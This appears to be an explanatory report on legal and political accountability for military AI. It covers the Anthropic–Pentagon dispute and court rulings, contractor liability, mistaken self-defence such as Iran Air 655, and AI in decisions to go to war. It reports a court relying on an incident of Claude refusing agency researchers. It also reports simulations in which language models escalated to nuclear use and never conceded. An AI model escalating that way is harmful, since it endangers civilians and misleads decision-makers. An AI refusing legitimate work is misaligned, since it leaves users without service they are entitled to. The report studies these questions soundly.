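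The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a real arrangement of this kind. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic's models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic hands each model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor and, according to evidence the government did not rebut, cannot then alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each model before approving it. If such a model had summarised the evidence on the warehouse, its developer could truthfully say it knew nothing about the case.

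A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". That covers the decision to attack but leaves open who is responsible if the tool is defective.

### What the contract settles

A warranty is a promise about the quality of a product. The US government's standard terms for commercial products have long included a warranty that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract, so the wording of that description matters. At the warehouse, a model sold to "detect vehicles in satellite images" would have worked as described, but one sold to "identify drone workshops in towns" would not. The same terms generally excuse the supplier from paying for indirect losses caused by defects in products the government has accepted, though the government might get a repair or a refund.

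The supplier sets the permitted uses of its product. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or directly see how the department used Claude, so it would learn of a breach only if someone told it.

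The contract should also settle who decides when to install an update and whether the customer can go back to the old version. A supplier that can update a model remotely could change the model's behaviour before anyone has repeated the tests. A deployed Claude Gov model stays the same until the department approves a replacement.

Testers and investigators need a contractual right of access, or the supplier can refuse them on grounds of trade secrecy. They may need the supplier's test results, interviews with the supplier's engineers, and a copy of the model as it was on the day of the strike. Even government-owned records can be hard to reach if a contractor manages them, as US testers found when they lost access to their central store of test data.

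Someone must also keep the logs long enough for an inquiry to request them. If a platform company may delete them after 90 days, they could be gone by then. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, so an investigator would have to get them from the government or its contractors.

Commercial licences often require the customer to indemnify the supplier, which means covering the supplier's losses. US agencies generally cannot make open-ended promises to do this, because they would be committing money that Congress has not approved. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, does allow the Pentagon to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. Few contracts for military AI are public, so it is unclear whether any supplier of targeting software has this protection.

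### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The department wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also said that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

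The government objected that a private company should have no veto over military operations. The AI strategy of 9 January 2026 had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. According to Invezz, the strategy also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints".

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. According to an undisputed account by an Anthropic executive, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from sensitive contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company could not agree "in good conscience".

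The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. By then the war with Iran had begun, and US forces were reportedly using Claude in it.

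Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation and that it wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version.

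Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
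| Finding on free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | Failed contract talks, not criticism, led to the designation |
| Present effect | A permanent injunction blocks this designation and related orders | The designation remains in force |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to sabotage anything. It also thought the government's conduct did not fit its stated fears, since Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal.

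The appeals court in Washington did not need to find bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people might die as a result. They relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency. The California court described what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge in Washington thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

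Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by another law firm, asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would now also count as a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a similar objection from 17 former officials, who say the ruling could discourage developers from setting safeguards.

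On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from their work for it, though Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that they have no duty to do so without a specific written instruction.

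### Who should set the limits?

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is mainly a claim about reliability. The company trains Claude and studies how it fails, so it has good reason to warn customers away from uses the model cannot handle. Similarly, a helicopter maker can refuse to certify its aircraft for a five-tonne load without taking over the army's decisions. The government can test Anthropic's claim, and the limit should end once a model passes.

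The limit on mass surveillance depends more on the view that the law has fallen behind the technology. An AI company may well be right about that, but it lacks the special authority that elected legislators have to decide what the law should be.

The government's case is strongest on this point because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, a commander might have had to phone a supplier for permission during an emergency.

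But the law barely covers which software a commander may use, so using a system for a task it can't do reliably can be lawful until it goes wrong. The January strategy, as Invezz quotes it, also told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A department that has decided to take more risk particularly needs suppliers who will tell it what their products cannot do. And its right to decide how its forces fight does not oblige any company to sell to it. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, and the California court agreed that it was free to choose one.

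A contract could leave the final decision to the government and still make use of what the supplier knows. The supplier would list the uses it considers unreliable, with its evidence. A named official could override the list in writing and would then answer for the override. Anthropic would probably find this too weak, because it wanted a prohibition, but an investigator would at least know who had received the warning.

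Neither of Anthropic's limits would have protected the fish merchant, because the warehouse program analysed intelligence, which the policy allowed, and a person approved the attack. The dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, but Claude was reportedly used in Iran for decision support. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

### Can victims sue the supplier?

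The bakers' families could try to sue the software company in an American court, but they would face several barriers.

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. A Marine had drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if:

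- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the product met them;
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The defence fits a commercial model rather poorly, because the developer designed it for the general market, not to a military specification. It fits better if the government approved the details of the finished targeting system, such as the threshold. The duty to warn gives suppliers a reason to disclose bad test results, but it covers only known dangers, so a company that never tested its model at a port would have nothing to disclose.

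Claims arising from combat face a further barrier. The law that lets people sue the US government for some wrongs doesn't cover combat in wartime, and courts have extended this protection to contractors. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*. The supplier of the targeting software in the warehouse case would probably get the same protection, though its case for protection would be much weaker if it had ignored the military's instructions.

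Even if a court allowed the case, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold the logs. The company could also argue that the commander's approval, not its software, caused the deaths.

Some suits succeed. In 2024, 16 years after the litigation began, a jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis who had been held at Abu Ghraib prison. CACI appealed. The case concerned the abuse of prisoners, so it is of limited help to victims of a faulty program.

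Defenders of these protections reasonably worry that without them companies would refuse military work or raise their prices to cover lawsuits, and that judges are badly placed to second-guess decisions in battle. But the same rule also protects the government, which can leave families with nobody to sue and means that no court examines what the supplier knew. The False Claims Act offers a partial remedy. If a company lied about its test results to win a contract, the government could sue for three times its losses, and an employee who knew of the lie could start the case, but the families would receive none of the money.

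### Allies that depend on foreign platforms

An ally that buys a foreign system answers for the strikes it carries out using that system, but may have little control over the software. NATO acquired a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in 2025. If an ally's commander used such a platform to approve the warehouse strike, investigators in that country might need records that US secrecy rules could prevent the American supplier from handing over.

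The supplier's government can also cut off access. In March 2025, during a pause in intelligence sharing, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery it had been providing. A company can do the same on its own initiative. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that Israel was using its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. An ally whose platform relied on Claude could also lose it because of a dispute in Washington that did not involve the ally, such as the Anthropic dispute.

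Foreign pressure can restrain abuse, as Microsoft's decision may have done. And a state that builds its own system to avoid dependence could end up with a less accurate one, which might endanger more civilians.

### A proposal for "decision sovereignty"

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design that would let states use foreign or commercial models without giving up control. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's control over six elements of an AI-supported decision. The examples in the last column apply this definition to the warehouse.

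| Element | What the state controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | Lorry counts can prompt an inquiry but not a nomination |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles a task | Buildings in towns go to a senior analyst |
| Version | When to replace or restore a model | The coalition keeps the version its testers approved |
| Constraints | When the system refuses a task or refers it upwards | The system blocks scores based on old entries |
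| Audit | Logs and records of where data came from | The coalition keeps the logs after the contract ends |
| Action | Final approval | The commander decides whether to attack |

Commercial models would do the analysis, and state-controlled software would assign tasks, apply the rules and keep the records. All models would use a common output format, so that the state could replace one without rebuilding the rest of the system. No output could trigger an attack without human approval. Wei and Shu suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Allies could use different models as long as they shared formats for logs, rules and approvals.

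The design is untested. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and publish no trials or measurements. They also base it on their own method, the "Energetic Paradigm", and keep its inner workings secret, so outsiders can assess only the general outline.

Replacing a model is also difficult because models can behave very differently, as the *WARBENCH* tests showed. The coalition would have to set a new threshold and repeat its tests before relying on the replacement. It could prepare by keeping a second model tested and ready, at extra cost.

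The Pentagon already had much of this control over Claude Gov, including when to replace a model and what to ask it. The dispute was over constraints, which the proposal would put entirely under the state's control. That would stop a supplier from limiting lawful operations, but it would also remove an outside check on a government that wanted to loosen its own rules. If the state held the logs, investigators would not have to dispute access with the supplier, but the government could still keep the logs secret, as the United States has done with its findings on Minab.

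## What changes when the decision concerns sovereignty?

A state that controls its own models and logs can still start a war by mistake if a minister orders an attack on a neighbouring country because of a false alarm. AI could contribute to such an error by misinterpreting an aircraft or ship intrusion, or by attributing a cyberattack to the wrong state.

The head of government or the few ministers who make such decisions rarely see the raw evidence. Advisers summarise it for them, and much of it is too secret to share with most of the cabinet, let alone parliament. There is also less time to correct an error. A neighbour whose missile launcher has just been destroyed may retaliate within the hour, long before any inquiry can examine the logs. Meanwhile, the government has to justify the attack to its own voters and to states whose support it may need.

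### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against other states. The Charter makes exceptions for self-defence and for action authorised by the Security Council. A state may also use force on another's territory with that state's consent. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some states also claim a right to act against an imminent attack. Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council immediately.

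An intrusion is not necessarily an armed attack, so a program's "hostile" label on a track does not establish that an armed attack is taking place. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. A foreign warship may have a right to be in another state's territorial sea while passing through. A government can send fighters to intercept an unidentified aircraft, but bombing the base it came from requires a full self-defence justification.

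### Does an honest mistake excuse a state?

The Charter does not say what follows if a government sincerely but wrongly believes that it is under attack. On a strict reading, Article 51 applies only if an armed attack has occurred, so a state that uses force by mistake has broken the law, however careful it was. The International Court of Justice was similarly demanding in 2003, when it required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible for the incidents the US cited to justify attacking Iranian oil platforms. The court found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine that damaged a US warship "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", which was not enough. A model's estimate that a neighbour was 90% likely to be behind an intrusion might well fail the same test.

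On the other reading, a state acts lawfully if its mistake was honest and reasonable given the information it had. The United States suggested something like this after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, and Britain, France, Italy, Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively supports a narrow version for on-the-spot defence, when there is no time to deliberate.

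The strict rule, under which even a reasonable mistake is unlawful, makes the state that chose to use force responsible for its error. It also stops governments from using mistake as an easy excuse. But a state cannot wait for certainty while missiles approach. One compromise would be to treat a reasonable mistake as lawful but still require the state to pay for the damage.

In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs by Erskine and colleagues (2025) for Australia's defence department, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that the second reading probably applies to AI errors. Such an error would be unlawful unless the state had made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or had another recognised excuse. A reasonable state would presumably have trained the system on good data, tested it realistically and protected it from tampering,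 and might also have tried to hack its own system.

Deeks also considers a case in which an enemy corrupts a system's data and causes a state to attack an innocent third country. If the enemy tampered with the data before the state tested the system, the testers arguably should have noticed. If the tampering came later, the state has a better excuse, but it must persuade the third country of this before that country retaliates. That could require giving the country records from a secret warning system.

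International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI strengthens an existing trend away from judging states by their intentions, because opaque systems make a state of mind difficult or impossible to determine. Intent is easier to determine when a minister makes the decision, because a court can question the minister.

### Iran Air 655

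On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by civil and military aircraft. A US Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty examined the recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. They showed the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian transponder code.

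The crew thought they were watching an Iranian F-14 fighter descend towards them. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. After someone reported an F-14, others interpreted the data to match that report. The airliner did not respond to the ship's radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The missiles killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

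The system displayed information from which the crew could have worked out that the aircraft was an airliner, but they labelled it wrongly. Kahn and colleagues simplify this when they say the crew rejected a correct identification. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to compare readings on small numerical displays to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays. The inquiry blamed stress and unconscious distortion of the data, and recommended no discipline for the captain.

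Officials had already defended the attack. On the day it happened, Crowe told reporters that the aircraft had been descending outside the commercial route. On 14 July Vice President George Bush told the Security Council that the ship had acted in self-defence. Four days later Iran announced that it would accept a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians attribute this decision partly to a belief that the United States had shot down the airliner deliberately. The Pentagon did not publish the inquiry's report until August, and US officials did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters.

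The 1996 settlement provided $300,000 for each wage-earning Iranian victim and $150,000 for each of the others. It left open whether an honest mistake excused the United States.

### A confidence figure reaches the minister

Suppose an early-warning program reports a cruise missile approaching from a neighbouring country and recommends destroying the launcher. The object is really an air ambulance that has lost electrical power and descended. The minister has six minutes before the aircraft reaches the capital.

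The operator's screen shows "cruise missile, 92%", with a note underneath listing two assumptions. Engineers calibrated the score on recordings from exercises in which half the tracks were missiles. The program also treats an aircraft without a flight plan as suspicious, but the link that supplies the neighbour's flight plans has been down for 40 minutes. The operator passes the figure and the note to a duty general, whose staff shorten the message to "92% cruise missile". An adviser then tells the minister that the system is "more than 90% sure". Nobody has lied, but the minister hasn't seen the assumptions and so cannot tell that the actual probability might be quite different tonight.

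As with the software that flagged fighters in a city of a million people, the answer depends on the base rate. At 92%, the odds of a missile are 0.92 to 0.08, or 11.5 to 1, but only if half of such tracks are missiles. If the program otherwise performs as it did in the exercises, the corrected odds are:

odds of a missile = 11.5 × (share of missiles ÷ share of harmless aircraft)

| Share of such tracks that are missiles | Chance that this one is a missile |
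|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the exercises | 92% |
| 1 in 5 | 74% |
| 1 in 20 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |

No program can choose the right row by itself. The last row might be too alarming in a quiet year, and the second might be fair after a week of threats. Intelligence chiefs would have to estimate which row fits and answer for that estimate. Even the corrected figure is doubtful, because the broken link may have made every civil flight from the neighbour look suspicious.

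The six minutes are also misleading. The minister may need to order an interception or send people to shelters within that time, but destroying the launcher would not stop a missile already in the air. Destroying it might prevent a second launch, which is a reason to act quickly. If there is no other sign of an attack, however, the minister could first telephone the neighbour or wait for a fighter pilot to look at the aircraft. An alert should therefore give a separate deadline for each response, along with the assumptions behind the score and the name of whoever has checked them.

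### Attributing a cyberattack

A government that suspects a cyberattack usually has more time, but the evidence can be harder to interpret. Attackers reuse one another's code and sometimes plant false clues. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The attackers had made part of it resemble the work of a North Korean group, but the United States and Britain later attributed it to Russian military intelligence. A model that matched code to known groups could have identified the wrong country.

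Even a correct match may identify only the tool the hackers used. To hold a state responsible, a government must normally show that the hackers belonged to one of that state's agencies or acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Intercepted orders might prove this, but the government may be unwilling to reveal them.

Most intrusions also fall short of an armed attack. The victim may instead take countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the other state stop or repair the harm. According to the International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility, a state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk if its assessment proves wrong. A state that disables an innocent neighbour's servers because of an honest error in attribution may therefore have no excuse, even if the law would excuse a similar error about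 an incoming missile. The difference makes some sense, because a government with weeks to investigate has less need of the excuse.

### AI in the decision to go to war

In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) were among the first lawyers to study how AI might affect decisions to use force. Since then, the political scientists Toni Erskine and Steven Miller have led much of the research. In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), they distinguish automated self-defence, in which a machine starts the fighting, from decision support, in which leaders decide using a machine's predictions. They argue that research and regulation have concentrated on the battlefield and neglected the "war-room".

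They expect four complications. AI may displace human judgement, including the caution that an adversary is counting on leaders to show. Leaders may defer to its output and lose the habit of forming their own view. Opaque systems may leave a state unable to explain why it went to war. AI may also change how governments work, for example by altering chains of command.

Automation could also cause a signal to be misread. In another of Deeks's scenarios, one state's underwater drones approach a second state's drones and use sonar. The second state's drones jam the sonar, and the first state's drones fire warning shots. A human captain might have recognised the shots as a warning, but the second state's drones treat them as an attack and reply with missiles. Each state could say that its own system had worked as designed.

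Erskine and Miller expect the 18 US intelligence organisations to build their own AI systems. A president who uses these systems for decision support may therefore receive several conflicting assessments. The disagreement could be useful if it led someone to look for more evidence.

Erskine and Miller think AI will inevitably spread into decisions on the use of force, but acknowledge that their argument is speculative. They point to AI's growing use in intelligence analysis, reported trials of systems that predict attacks, and states' fear of falling behind. This evidence makes wider use likely, but it does not show that AI has already led any government to go to war.

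In Erskine's collection, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes suggest that AI could help leaders notice when an adversary is acting out of fear, and they give the Cuban missile crisis as one example. Benjamin Zala would limit governments to certain uses of AI-assisted warnings, such as calculating how to evade an attack. By the same reasoning, a minister could respond to a doubtful alert by moving aircraft out of danger rather than launching an attack.

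### Simulated crises with language models

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in such crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. Each turn, every model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

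The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times because of an accident, though its own choices had already been extreme. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position.

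GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a fixed end. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadline was the turn on which the game ended, so this result does not show how a model would behave with six minutes to think. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that this makes the effects of deadline and storyline hard to separate.

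The models' predictions could leave out risks that the models had identified, which matters for advisers. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 then attacked. A minister who received only the prediction would have missed the warning about a possible strike, which was more useful.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* is much larger but simpler. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models recommended actions from a fixed list, and the researchers asked every version of each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often (8% of answers) and GLM most often (23%). Most of these choices were threats. Gemini recommended both no escalation (58%) and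 nuclear use (1.9%) more often than any other model.

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, so an adviser could not rely on a single answer. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option, much as a frightened official might when asking a question.

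Neither experiment measures how a government would behave with AI advice. Payne's models commanded states instead of advising them, and the contest may have encouraged aggression because it always produced a winner. The benchmark's fixed options exclude answers such as "find out more", and its questions have no correct answer. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, accept that it is debatable how far simulations apply to real operations, but still conclude that general-purpose models do not automatically show restraint when the stakes are high. That conclusion is reasonable, though some models' low scores in the benchmark show that the tendency to escalate varies between models.

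Few studies compare models with people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites a wargame of a US-China conflict, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. An experiment that gave ministers or officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice would be more informative than another contest between models.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

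The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, have not. Britain, France and the United States made the promise jointly at the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision.

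These promises differ in scope. A promise that covers only the final decision would allow software to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a president gave the order. US planning guidance from 2024 went further and promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The REAIM Blueprint for Action from the same year used similar words. Neither text defines what the person must be able to do, and no outsider can inspect a nuclear command system to check whether the promise is kept. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the General Assembly's resolution on the subject, which suggests that they do not want others to set the terms of these promises.

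Human control worked in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported five approaching American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed them. A president who received only a software summary of the combined satellite and radar data would still formally make the decision, but would have neither an independent reason to doubt the system nor a second source to check it against.

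### Answering to parliament

Countries differ on whether a government needs parliament's approval to use force. German law generally requires the Bundestag to approve armed deployments abroad, though approval can come afterwards in an emergency. A US president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. British governments have no legal duty to hold a vote, and in April 2018 Britain bombed chemical weapons sites in Syria without one. Parliaments have no time to hold a debate during a six-minute alert, so members will usually have to question ministers afterwards.

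Getting answers about decisions to go to war has been difficult even when no AI was involved. Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq reported 13 years after the war began. It found that the government had presented judgements about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. Officials had dropped caveats from the intelligence.

The inquiry could at least read minutes and memoranda. In the Australian National University's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series*, political scientist Sarah Logan points out that AI does not produce the kind of documents this form of accountability depends on. She argues that investigators can manage without them, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did by using new forms of evidence. Such evidence may help establish who was responsible after a catastrophe, but a parliament that wants to correct a warning system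 before the next alert needs records from the government.

Deeks recommends that defence departments be open about their reviews of AI errors and consider using reviews of civilian casualties as a model, though the inconsistent US records of those casualties are a discouraging precedent. For a warning system, a committee with security clearance could ask for every version of the message, from the operator's screen to the minister's briefing. It could then find out who removed the assumptions without publishing how the radar works.

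Parliament could also settle some questions before a crisis. It could require two independent sources for any strike on another state, or forbid ministers to order such a strike on a software warning alone. Governments may object that an enemy could exploit a published rule, or that a real attack might leave only one working sensor. A law could partly address these concerns by restricting only strikes across the border, leaving forces free to intercept anything already coming towards them.
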